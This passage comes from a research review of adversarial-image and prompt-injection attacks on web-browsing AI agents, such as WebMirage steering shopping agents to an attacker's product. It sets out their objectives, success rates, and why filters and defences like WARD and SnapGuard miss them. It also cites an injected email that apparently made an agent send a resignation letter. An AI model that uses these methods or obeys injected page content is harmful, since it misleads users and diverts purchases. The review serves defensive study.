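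Several differences could explain this. The reimplementation was written without the original code and may be worse. The original attack usually had to produce a click at particular coordinates, while this one had to produce a description of an action in words. Mind2Web also supplies real action histories, whereas the WebInject study used random ones. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but it does suggest that WebInject's original rates depend on conditions that don't always hold.

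### What 30 people could see

Thirty people were shown pages from MIRAGE and the rebuilt WebInject and had to choose which was malicious. They picked WebInject's page in 55 of 60 comparisons, far more than the roughly 30 expected by chance.

Because the participants had to choose one of the two, the study can't show whether MIRAGE is hard to notice. If everyone found MIRAGE's picture slightly odd and WebInject's page very odd, they would all pick WebInject, and MIRAGE would get a perfect score even though everyone had noticed it. The study also can't show that ordinary users would notice WebInject, since shoppers don't have a second version of the page for comparison or a researcher telling them that one of the two is malicious. The researchers could have tested whether people notice each attack by showing one page at a time, including some unaltered ones, and asking whether anything was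 wrong.

The 60 comparisons also used only two pairs of screenshots, each judged by 30 people. Other pages might have given a different result, particularly since Dai and colleagues report that MIRAGE's changes can be noticeable on simple, light backgrounds.

### WebMirage: following the picture around the page

Han and colleagues designed WebMirage for a seller who doesn't know where their image will appear on the page. Suppose the plant shop lists four ferns and the attacker's is number 3. If the attacker optimizes the trigger only for `click('3')`, it will push the model to write "3". If the shop then moves the attacker's fern to position 7, the trigger may make the agent click another seller's plant.

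WebMirage first finds all the positions on the page that could hold the same kind of item, such as the places in a grid of products. In every round of the search, it puts the attacker's picture in one of them and fills the others with different competing pictures. It then rebuilds the agent's list of elements and looks up the number that the attacker's item has received. In slightly simplified notation, the search minimises

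$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(I(v+\delta,\,k,\,z),\;q_k,\;y_k\right)\right]$$

where *v* is the picture, δ is the perturbation, *k* is the position and *z* stands for the competing pictures. *I* is the resulting screenshot, *q*<sub>k</sub> is the text of the prompt and *y*<sub>k</sub> is the target output. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many such pages. Since *y*<sub>k</sub> contains a different number for different positions, no fixed number can keep the loss low. The perturbation has to make the model choose the attacker's item, whatever its number.

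The second idea is to shorten the target. Han and colleagues analysed each agent's code to find which parts of the answer reach the browser, and computed the loss only for those parts. The average target shrank from 88 tokens to 9.5, and the average attack success rate rose from 70.4% to 91.9%.

### Results for WebMirage

Of the 2,250 test tasks, 1,710 were on 13 public websites where users shop, book accommodation, or look for tutors and help at home. The other 540 used the shop in VisualWebArena. On the public sites, the researchers replaced one picture locally in a controlled browser and uploaded nothing. They ran the SeeAct and WebVoyager agent frameworks with five open models, and two versions of the VisualWebArena agent with a sixth.

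The researchers kept only tasks in which the agent chose something else without the attack, so each click on the attacker's item differs from the agent's original choice.

| Agent | EIA | Wu and colleagues | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, with accessibility tree | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
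| VisualWebArena, with marks on the screenshot | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |

WebMirage averages 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Receiving the accessibility tree along with the screenshot didn't protect the agent in the third row, because the attacker's item was a legitimate entry in the tree. The altered pixels only had to make the model choose that item.

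WebMirage outperforms the older attacks partly because they were adapted to a new task. EIA was made for form fields, but here its text had to get the agent to select a product. The researchers gave Chameleon a fixed number as its target, which makes it likely to fail when the numbers change. WebMirage still reached 70.4% when it had to reproduce the model's entire answer, so its shorter target explains only a small part of its lead over Chameleon. Most of that lead probably comes from varying the page and updating the number.

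The figures in the table come from new user requests on page arrangements already used in the search. When Han and colleagues tested SeeAct on the public sites with new arrangements, the success rate fell by less than five percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by five to eight points for help at home. In a harder shopping test, they moved the picture three times and changed the competing products, and WebMirage still succeeded in 80% of cases.

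The picture's size made a larger difference. On pages with four equally large pictures, the average ASR was 62.8% when the attacker's picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This probably helps explain the lower rates of 69% to 80% on the site for help at home, which uses small thumbnails. A website could make the attack harder by showing smaller pictures, but people would also see less of the products.

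### From one click to a finished purchase

The tests of WebInject did not show whether an agent would notice a wrong click and go back. When Han and colleagues let SeeAct continue to the end of each task on the public sites, it almost never corrected the mistake. It clicked on the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Of the 265 runs that stopped between the click and completion, about 91% ended because of login requirements, pop-ups or pages that failed to load. The agent itself went off course in only 25.

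This control is fairly limited. The attacker's item competes with others that would also suit the user, so someone who asks for a fern still gets a fern. When the picture was visible but unrelated to the request, SeeAct chose it in only 1.8% of cases. Limited control may be enough for a dishonest seller, since customers who receive roughly what they asked for are unlikely to complain. An attacker who wants passwords or files would need something closer to the patches of Aichberger and colleagues.

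### The same run, counted in different ways

The high rates in these studies measure different things, and a model can produce the target output without doing what the attacker wanted. Suppose a seller computes a trigger for a fern in a clay pot while the listing is number 3. The target output is "Click on the fern in the clay pot", followed by `click('3')`. Before the user arrives, the shop changes the listing's number to 7 and gives number 3 to a rival's fern. The model still writes the target output word for word, but the browser opens the rival's page and the agent puts the rival's fern in the basket.

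| Test | What it checks | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | The model's output matches the target text exactly | Success |
| Dai and colleagues, first stage | A sentence describes the target action | Success |
| Dai and colleagues, second stage | The agent picks the right action and element | Failure |
| Han and colleagues | The browser clicks on the attacker's item | Failure |
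| Wu and colleagues | The final state of the site, or the agent's answer, fits the attacker's goal | Failure |

An exact-match test can also count a successful attack as a failure. If the model's explanation differs from the target text but is followed by `click('7')`, the attacker still gets the sale.

Aichberger and colleagues have good reason to require an exact match, because their target is a complete program that does the same thing wherever the picture appears. The first-stage rate in the MIRAGE study is harder to defend as a measure of harm, because with Phi-4 the rebuilt WebInject got the right description in 81.6% of tasks but the right element in only 17.2%. Counting the browser's action avoids this problem, though a click doesn't show that a purchase was completed. MIRAGE's 98.5% with OpenClaw and WebMirage's 91.9% therefore don't show which attack is stronger.

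### Does the picture work on other models?

All of these attacks are much weaker against a model the attacker can't inspect, unless it is closely related to one the attacker used. WebMirage kept most of its effect on close relatives of the original model but mostly failed on other model families. In those families, the image still lowered the loss for the target command by 32% to 70%, making the command more likely but usually not changing what the model did.

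A patch doesn't always transfer to a related model. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three models from the Llama 3.2 series, and it failed on the fourth. Their target output was a 33-token program in which every token had to be right, while WebMirage needed only a short command. That may account for the different results.

Dai and colleagues also tested commercial models. Images computed on LLaVA led SeeAct to the attacker's element in 8.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 13.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plain text in the same part of the page did about as well. The simplest version, which just stated the target action, succeeded in 13.5% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 5.5% with Gemini. An attacker who can't compute gradients for the agent's model is therefore little more likely to succeed with a computed image than with a written instruction, though the image is less conspicuous.

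### Defences that also stop the agent from working

Han and colleagues tested several defences against WebMirage. They had selected tasks the agents could complete, so normal performance without a defence was 100% by definition.

| Defence | Normal tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blurring | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise of up to 8 units | 90.2% | 81.4% |
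| Random noise of up to 16 units | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The first three image treatments helped a little. Stronger noise halved the attack's success but also stopped the agent from completing about four in ten normal tasks. The researchers reused the same pictures as before, so an attacker who included the compression or blurring in the search might succeed more often.

Three defences made for other attacks on web agents had almost no effect on WebMirage, which still had success rates between 86.5% and 91.9%. One looks for injected text, another compares descriptions of the pictures, and the third judges whether an action is risky. WebMirage adds no text, and clicking on a product is an ordinary action for a shopping agent.

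The researchers also designed a defence against WebMirage. It replaces the simple element labels with random six-character codes that change at every step. On shopping tasks with SeeAct, this reduced the average ASR from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent then completed only 15.9% of its normal tasks. Most of the protection may have come from the agent failing to copy the codes correctly, which would stop it from selecting any item, including the attacker's. Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle such codes, but leave open whether the defence would still work afterwards.

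## Why do content filters miss these triggers?

Content filters inspect page text, code or screenshots and flag suspected injections. WebMirage got past a filter for injected text because the attack adds no text to the page. Filters miss other triggers for other reasons. Some of these weaknesses would be fairly easy to fix, but others are harder because harmless pages contain much the same things as malicious ones.

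### Ten filters and six attacks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested ten filters on six published attacks against web agents. They first released the benchmark in October 2025. It contains 991 malicious texts and 2,022 malicious images, along with 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images of similar kinds. The researchers sorted the attacks by who the attacker is, what the attacker can change, what access they have to the model, and which of the agent's inputs the change reaches:

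| Attack | Attacker | What changes | Access | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | Site user | One picture | White-box or black-box | Screenshot, picture and its description |
| EIA | Site owner | Form fields with a note | Black-box | Screenshot, tree, HTML |
| Pop-up | Site owner | Pop-ups | Black-box | Screenshot, tree, list of elements |
| WASP | Site user | Posts | Black-box | Screenshot, tree, list of elements, HTML |
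| WebInject | Site owner | Pixels of the page | White-box | Screenshot, HTML |
| VPI | Site user or owner | Pop-ups, emails, messages | Black-box | Screenshot, tree, list of elements, HTML |

In VWA-Adv, the picture attack that Wu and colleagues tested in VisualWebArena, a captioning model produces the malicious text when it describes the altered picture.

Two people read every malicious text and both agreed that 601 were explicit instructions. The other 390 come from EIA and VWA-Adv and are mostly plain statements, such as a false price for a product or a note that a field is the right one for the address.

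The filters work in quite different ways:

| Filter | Input | How it decides | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | Text | Asks a model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text; raises an alarm if the code is missing | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptArmor | Text | Asks GPT-4o whether the text contains an injection | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| Embedding-T | Text | Converts the text into numbers and sorts them with a simple classifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |
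| PromptGuard | Text | Uses a small classifier trained by Meta | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| DataSentinel | Text | Works like KAD, with a model trained against simulated attackers | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | Image | Answers whether the image contains an injection | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Image | Answers the same question | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JailGuard | Image | Alters the image in several ways and checks whether a model's descriptions differ | 6.8% | 4.5% |
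| Embedding-I | Image | Converts the image into numbers and sorts them with a simple classifier | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | Image | Uses a version trained on harmless and malicious images | 20.8% | 9.3% |

When an alarm from any one filter counted as a detection, the text filters together caught 30.8% of the malicious texts, with 1.7% false alarms. The image filters caught 49.7% of the malicious images, with 13.8% false alarms. Requiring a majority of the filters to agree removed all false alarms but also nearly all detections.

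A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. For the four filters with an adjustable threshold, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random malicious item scores higher than a random harmless one. The results were between 52% and 61%, compared with 50% for random scores.

The averages depend on how many examples of each attack the benchmark contains, so the rates for individual attacks are more useful:

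| Attack | Caught by at least one text filter | Caught by at least one image filter |
|---|---|---|
| EIA with an instruction | 100% | 84.1% |
| EIA without an instruction | 0% | not tested |
| VPI | 98.2% on web pages, 71.0% in emails and messages | 95.2% |
| WASP | 60.7% | 100% |
| VWA-Adv, description with an instruction | 40.4% | 28.9% of pictures and 12.0% of screenshots, for both kinds together |
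| VWA-Adv, description without an instruction | 8.3% | as above |
| Pop-up | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| WebInject | no text to check | 12.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the filters largely fail to detect attacks that contain no explicit instructions or that use imperceptible perturbations. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so some of these rates may be out of date.

### The filter and the agent may get different versions of the page

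In the benchmark, GPT-4o caught 0.9% of the malicious pop-ups when given their text and 75.5% when given a screenshot. According to Liu and colleagues, other text in the pop-up obscures the instruction, while the screenshot shows a large box that doesn't belong on the page. A filter that receives only the text of the agent's accessibility tree therefore lacks the most obvious sign of the attack.

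Conversely, an agent can receive an `aria-label` through the accessibility tree, but even a better screenshot filter would miss it because the label isn't in the image.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much a page's format matters when every format contains the injection. They built 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one attacked page and a clean copy. They converted every page into HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and kept only pairs in which the injection appeared in all four. Sixteen models then classified the pages in the three text formats.

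The models often caught an attack in one format and missed it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best format and 87.7% when catching an attack in any format counted. In Markdown, detection dropped by about 14 to 16 percentage points for some types of attack, but by only about four for those that openly tell the model to ignore its previous instructions.

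Converting a real page into the filter's input can also remove the injection. Scripts may add text after the filter has checked the HTML. With pixel triggers, the filter may shrink the screenshot more than the agent's software does and so average out the perturbation.

The remedy is to run the filter on exactly what the model receives. The agent's developer can do that, but a separate security product that scans web traffic can't, because it never gets the finished prompt. An agent that uses both a tree and a screenshot needs a check on each, and the false alarms from both add up. But a filter on the model's input would skip `display:none` text that never reaches the agent, which should prevent some false alarms.

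### Many triggers contain no recognisable instruction

At least one of the text filters in WAInjectBench caught 288 of the 601 texts with an explicit instruction, or 48%. Excluding the pop-ups, which the filters nearly always missed, the rate was 74%. The filters caught 17 of the 390 texts without an instruction, or 4%. In a separate test, when the researchers rewrote the WASP posts to remove the explicit instruction but keep the attacker's goal, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

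Filters are usually trained on examples of injections, most of which are commands addressed to a model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a single-author study unconnected with the benchmark above, shows how closely detectors depend on their training data. Liu tested 15 detectors on emails, tables, code and output from agents' tools, with each threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark whose format matched part of its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

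PIGuard's training data also included, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection. Liu placed these instructions in product names inside a shop's database records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records whose instruction was in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

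These studies tested only instructions in readable language, which should be easier to detect. None tested a trigger computed with GCG, which may contain no readable instruction, so we can only guess how their filters would respond. KAD raises an alarm only if the text influences the filter's own model, and the researchers ran it on a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The universal triggers of Johnson and colleagues had no effect on a later version of that model, so KAD would probably have missed them.

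Newer models are much better at recognising ordinary injections. Based on the rates Chen and colleagues report for HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks, with 14.3% false alarms, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80%, with 4.0% false alarms. But their collection could hardly contain an attack that models fail to recognise, because a page needed at least four of six votes from three leading models that it contained an instruction to redirect an agent. The high detection rates are therefore little evidence of how well models catch triggers without instructions.

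More training examples would help with known attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained Embedding-T on half of the WASP posts, it caught 90% of the rest but none of the texts from other attacks.

Better training isn't enough to make a filter catch some triggers, because their words are harmless in themselves. A note about where to enter an address is true beside the shop's own form field. A filter can't recognise an attacker's copy of the note without knowing where the typed address goes, or a false price without knowing the real one.

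Knowing the user's request might also help a filter. Liu gave the request to two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and asked them whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught 54% to 78% of the injections in two agent benchmarks, while the best specialised detector caught 82% and 100%. Larger models might do better, but they could still miss an attack that only makes the agent choose another fern or type the right address into the wrong field, because those actions fit the request.

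### Pixel changes leave nothing to read

WebInject changes a screenshot so slightly that the headings and buttons stay legible and every picture still shows the same thing. A program that extracts text from the screenshot should find practically the same words before and after the change, and a filter that checks the page's text or images has nothing unusual to detect.

GPT-4o caught none of the 500 WebInject screenshots in WAInjectBench. Of these screenshots, 12.8% were flagged by at least one image filter, but so were 16.8% of the harmless screenshots. The detections were therefore probably chance. The comparison is slightly unfair because half of the harmless screenshots had marks drawn over the page elements and the WebInject ones did not. The filters did better on the separate pictures from VWA-Adv, flagging 28.9% of the altered pictures and 4.4% of the harmless ones.

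The filters may also miss perturbations because these rarely transfer between models. JailGuard checks whether its own model's descriptions of an image change when the image is altered slightly, which works only if the perturbation affects that model. The benchmark ran JailGuard with MiniGPT-4, but the attackers had computed their perturbations on other models. JailGuard flagged 5.4% of the WebInject screenshots and 5.0% of the harmless ones. It might work better with the agent's own model, but the researchers didn't test that.

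When an agent uses a captioning model, the model turns the perturbed image into a text description that a text filter can check. Text filters caught 40.4% of the VWA-Adv descriptions that contained an instruction.

Li and Li (2026) found in *MPIDetector* that models can notice WebInject's noise when told to look for it. With a general prompt about injections in images, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 66.2% of 500 WebInject screenshots, and two other models caught about 10% to 12%. When a second prompt told the models to examine the page's texture and colours before reading it, Gemini caught 99.8% and the others caught 83.4% and 67.0%, with no false alarms on 500 harmless images.

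The harmless images in this test came from a collection of yoga photographs and another set of miscellaneous images, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary web pages the filter would flag. The prompt given to the models describes the particular grain and tints that WebInject leaves. It also describes real websites as using mostly flat, clean colours, so an online shop full of plant photographs might cause a lot of false alarms.

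Still, the test shows that a limit of 16 doesn't make a perturbation undetectable. People could usually pick out the rebuilt WebInject too. Attacks confined to one photograph may be harder to notice, but Li and Li didn't test MIRAGE or WebMirage.

The paper also tested a simple measure of visual noise with a fixed threshold, which flagged every image, malicious or harmless. It calls the harmless images web screenshots, but its totals match the set that is mostly yoga photographs. A fixed threshold apparently can't tell a perturbation from the texture of a normal picture, but the test doesn't show how it would do on plain web pages.

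### The harmful destination is in the code

In Zhang and colleagues' test attacks, the screenshot doesn't show where a button leads. For example, a pop-up displays a notice that the user's session has expired, and its button leads to a fake login page, a malicious download or a request for permissions. Thousands of legitimate sites use the same wording.

Without a defence, agents completed the harmful act in 89.3% of runs when given a screenshot and a list of elements, and in 92.0% when given only a screenshot. Three filters from WAInjectBench flagged none of these pages, so both rates stayed the same. One of the filters reads the page's text, which contains the button's label but not its destination.

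Access to the code may not be enough either. WARD, a 2026 filter, is designed to take in the user's task, the screenshot and the HTML, but its larger version lowered the two rates only to 87.0% and 91.5%. Several of the defences reduced the attacks to almost zero on pop-ups from an older benchmark that state the harmful task openly. These defences seem to have learned to detect suspicious wording and give little weight to links.

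SnapGuard, which works from screenshots alone, did much better, lowering the rates to 15.9% and 24.3%. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, and the plain borders of the test screenshots pushed many pages past its threshold. It caught the attacks because of how the researchers had laid out the pages, and the button's destination had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD on their attack pages, and none of the attacks succeeded afterward. They also tested it on the same pop-ups with legitimate notices and no harmful link. It flagged 38.9% of these for agents with only a screenshot and 76.7% for agents with a list of elements, up from 1.1% before the training. The filter had apparently learned to recognize the pop-ups by their appearance, which doesn't distinguish legitimate ones from malicious ones.

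Checking the destination itself before the agent clicks would be a better remedy. This would cause some false alarms too, since honest shops send customers to other companies' sites to pay or log in. It also wouldn't stop an attack like WebMirage, in which the agent clicks on a real product on the shop's own site.

### Can a filter find strange strings by their perplexity?

A language model can measure how strange a GCG trigger looks, usually by its perplexity. The filter runs a language model over the text and records the probability that the model gave to each token before reading it:

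$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th token and *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose a button label has four tokens with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 25% and 40%. Their product is 1%, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If each token in a string of gibberish has a probability of 0.01%, the perplexity is 10,000.

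Averaging perplexity over a whole page can hide such a string. If a 1,000-token page contains a 20-token trigger with a perplexity of 10,000, and the rest of the text has a perplexity of 20, the page as a whole has a perplexity of only about 22.6. The filter can avoid this by measuring short windows separately. *Baseline Defenses* used ten-token windows, and in this example a window inside the trigger would score 10,000.

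There is fairly good evidence that perplexity filters work against attacks that are gibberish. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) tested strings computed to make a language model treat unrelated texts as similar. A perplexity filter could remove the nonsensical ones, including those made with HotFlip, with few or no false alarms. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which studied jailbreaks, GCG could not easily find strings that both worked and had low perplexity, and its success rate dropped.

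A perplexity filter would probably flag many standard GCG triggers in an accessibility tree. It would not detect pixel changes, and it would do little against the notes in EIA, which are ordinary sentences. When Li and Li tested one on 210 malicious texts, mostly written in normal language, it caught two. It also flagged 37 of 120 harmless texts.

### Ordinary pages are full of strange text

Those 37 false alarms are a bigger problem than the missed attacks. Web pages contain product codes, file names, prices, misspelt reviews and long link addresses, all of which are hard for a language model to predict. The accessibility tree can add more, such as file addresses in place of missing image descriptions.

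Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, URLs and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so they could cause many false alarms. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a similar 2023 finding by Alon and Kamfonas, who tested perplexity as the only signal.

Harmless text also varies so much that it can be less predictable than an attack. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared clean documents with fluent malicious ones written to disrupt a system that answers questions from retrieved texts. For general questions, a random malicious document had a higher perplexity than a random clean one in 54.8% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. For financial texts, the figure was only 19.7%, meaning the clean document usually had the higher perplexity. GCG strings would stand out much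 more than these fluent attacks.

Trained detectors have trouble with unusual formats as well. Liu found that PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless GitHub project descriptions, but only 5.6% of them without the markup. The false alarms came from tables, badges and links. PIGuard also gave its highest score to a message confirming a password update. Another detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of harmless database records from a simulated shop and airline. Its low rate on web pages would have been a poor guide to its performance in an agent.

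Invisible text is the other obvious warning sign. A filter can compare the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flag any text that appears only in the tree. That would catch AdvAgent's labels and hidden GCG triggers, but it would also flag the legitimate hidden text that blind users rely on.

The two signs would work better together, because a long, unreadable label that no sighted user can see is more suspicious than a product code or an ordinary hidden label. None of these studies measured how often harmless accessibility trees contain such a label, so it is unknown how useful the combination would be.

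### Ten malicious pages in a million

False alarms matter so much because malicious pages are rare. Suppose an agent's users open a million pages, ten of which are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pages. The filter catches nine of the malicious pages but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 560 is real.

The false-alarm rate affects this result far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% adds one real alarm. With detection held at 90%, other false-alarm rates give the following:

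| False-alarm rate | Harmless pages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8% (GPT-6 Astra, accessibility tree) | about 138,000 | 0.007% |
| 5.8% (BrowseSafe-Guard, accessibility tree) | about 58,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.5% (the example) | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 47% |

The two measured rates come from Chen and colleagues, who developed BrowseSafe-Guard and trained it on other pages from the same collection. The rates would probably be lower in everyday browsing, because the harmless pages in that test are copies of attacked pages with the injection left out and still contain any legitimate instructions that surrounded it.

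In the same study, the researchers started with pages that a working browser agent had opened between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the roughly 603,000 that the agent's classifier had flagged and added a sample that matched a list of suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidates, and their panel of three models confirmed an injection in 58,036, or 5.3%. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The panel may have missed some attacks, particularly those without clear instructions.

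False alarms also add up across the items on a page and the pages in a task. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 6.7 comments or issue reports per page in one part of their data. If the combined text filters wrongly flag 2.5% of these items, and the errors are independent, they wrongly flag 15.5% of the pages. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of pages, an agent that opens 20 pages per task would be interrupted in almost one task in ten.

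Developers therefore have to set a strict threshold, which makes the filter miss attacks it could otherwise catch. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, PIGuard at its normal setting caught about three quarters of the injections and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs. With the threshold raised to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 2.1% of the injections. The best detector still caught 82.2% at the same false alarm rate, but that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms on a million pages, twice as many as in the example.

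## Which defences help, and do they hold against an attacker who knows them?

Developers of web agents can supplement content filters by removing parts of a page before the model gets it, training the model to ignore injected instructions, or checking each action before the browser carries it out. Checks on actions have done well in some published tests. But most tests use fixed attacks, and several defences do much worse when the attacker knows how they work and adjusts to them.

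### Removing text that the user can't see

Dropping all invisible text would break icon buttons and elements that fade in, so a workable rule must be more selective. The agent's software could use the visible wording whenever there is any. If the plant shop's button reads "Add to basket" on screen, the software can pass on those words and ignore a different `aria-label`. A button that shows only a magnifying glass would keep its label, but the software could shorten the label to a few words, which is enough for "Search". For transparent form fields, the software could wait until the page has finished loading and leave out any that are still invisible.

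These rules should keep out EIA's transparent field and most of AdvAgent's long strings. A short false label on an icon would still get through. Some sites would also stop working, because developers often lay a transparent checkbox, which receives the clicks, over a styled picture of one.

The software can also compare the accessibility tree with the text it recognises in the screenshot. Much of the text found only in the tree is legitimate, so labelling it as less trustworthy makes more sense than deleting it. Text recognition adds a delay, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, measured at about 1.8 seconds per screenshot for two passes on an ordinary processor.

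Zhang and colleagues didn't include either approach in their comparison of defences, so it's hard to say how many normal tasks each would disrupt. Neither would protect against altered pixels.

### Altering pictures to disturb a perturbation

In Han and colleagues' tests of WebMirage, slightly altering the images before the model received them helped only a little, and stronger noise also disrupted many normal tasks.

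JailGuard, which detects attacks by altering pictures, also did poorly in a second test. When Du and colleagues ran it on the images from WAInjectBench, it caught 2% of the WebInject screenshots. It flagged 45% of the altered pictures from VWA-Adv, but also 54% of the harmless pictures, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. Liu and colleagues measured only 4.5% false alarms for JailGuard on the same benchmark, which suggests the results depend heavily on the setup. Each check took about six seconds and needed almost 14 gigabytes of graphics memory.

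### WARD: a filter for code and screenshots

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix two weaknesses of earlier filters. Most checked only text or only images, and many flagged harmless pages that contained ordinary instructions.

They trained WARD in three stages:

1. It learned from about 178,000 page samples, roughly half of them harmless. A language model wrote ordinary messages for many of the harmless samples and put them into the same kinds of pop-ups, banners and comments as the attacks, so that their appearance alone wouldn't give the attacks away.
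2. It learned from pages with extra text aimed at the filter itself rather than the agent. Before this stage, such text could lower the larger version's detection rate on one set of attacks to 17%. Afterwards the rate was 100%.
3. A language model kept revising its injections in response to WARD's verdicts, and WARD trained on the ones that had got past it.

The finished filter caught every attack in the researchers' test sets from EIA, WASP and two pop-up benchmarks. On WARD's own test pages it caught at least 99.6%, with about 1% false alarms. It can finish checking a page while the agent's model is still choosing an action, since a check took about 2.3 seconds and the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds.

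In normal tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, WARD wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 0.35% of steps. That is low for a filter of this kind, but a rate of 0.25% would still produce about 2,500 false alarms on a million pages. Only two or three of the 802 tasks failed because of WARD. This figure probably understates the disruption, because it excludes false alarms in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

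The same comparison includes BrowseSafe, a detector from Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. It raised no false alarms on WARD's test pages but caught only 19.4% of the attacks. BrowseSafe reads only HTML, so it could not detect the attacks that appeared only in the screenshot. The comparison also favours WARD because the test pages came from the same procedure as WARD's training pages.

WARD's software reduces the HTML to text and tag names before the filter reads it. This step appears to discard link addresses and `aria-label` attributes. If it does, WARD can't check where a button leads, and it could miss a trigger in a label that an agent reading the accessibility tree would receive.

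Second, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may not work against pixel changes such as WebInject's. They consider those attacks less practical because the attacker needs control of the page and gradients from the agent's model or a similar one. However, WebMirage doesn't need control of the page, only of one product picture.

### SnapGuard: a filter without a large model

SnapGuard works from the screenshot alone and doesn't use a language model. It first calculates how sharply the brightness changes from each pixel to the next, and how much this varies across the page. An online shop full of photographs and small print has both sharp edges and smooth areas, so it gets a high value. SnapGuard flags screenshots with unusually low values. It then runs text recognition on the screenshot and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which brings out faint text. It also treats suspicious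 phrases, such as requests for a click or a password, as a warning sign.

| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard |
|---|---|
| WebInject screenshots | 53% |
| Screenshots containing a picture altered by VWA-Adv | 13% |
| Pictures altered by VWA-Adv, on their own | 75% |
| EIA screenshots | 80% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% |
| Harmless pictures | 4% |

SnapGuard's result for WebInject looks promising, since GPT-4o detected none of these screenshots. But Du and colleagues didn't test the same pages without the perturbation, so SnapGuard may have responded partly to the pages' plain layout, as it did to the borders in Zhang and colleagues' test pages.

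When a picture altered by VWA-Adv was part of a full screenshot, SnapGuard flagged the screenshot about as often as it flagged a harmless page. It did far better on the picture alone, so a developer might try checking every image on a page separately. But on a page with 20 harmless pictures, a false-alarm rate of 4% per picture would cause at least one false alarm about 56% of the time if the errors were independent.

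### Training the model to resist injections

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to test its browser agent. The attacker is a language model that proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent and returns its full reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks, and then trains the agent on those attacks.

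In one of OpenAI's examples, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a letter of resignation to the user's boss, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent after finding this class of attacks. It doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded before or after the training, and it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

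Anthropic does publish attack success rates. In August 2025, it reported on a preview of its Chrome extension. The preview used new instructions in the prompt, a block on certain categories of websites, and early classifiers. By November, Anthropic was also rewarding Claude during training for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web content, and had improved the classifiers that scan outside content. VentureBeat gives later figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report released with the model.

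| System | Test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, August 2025 | Browser agent acting without the user's approval | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser agent, 100 attempts per test environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent in a graphical interface, after 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

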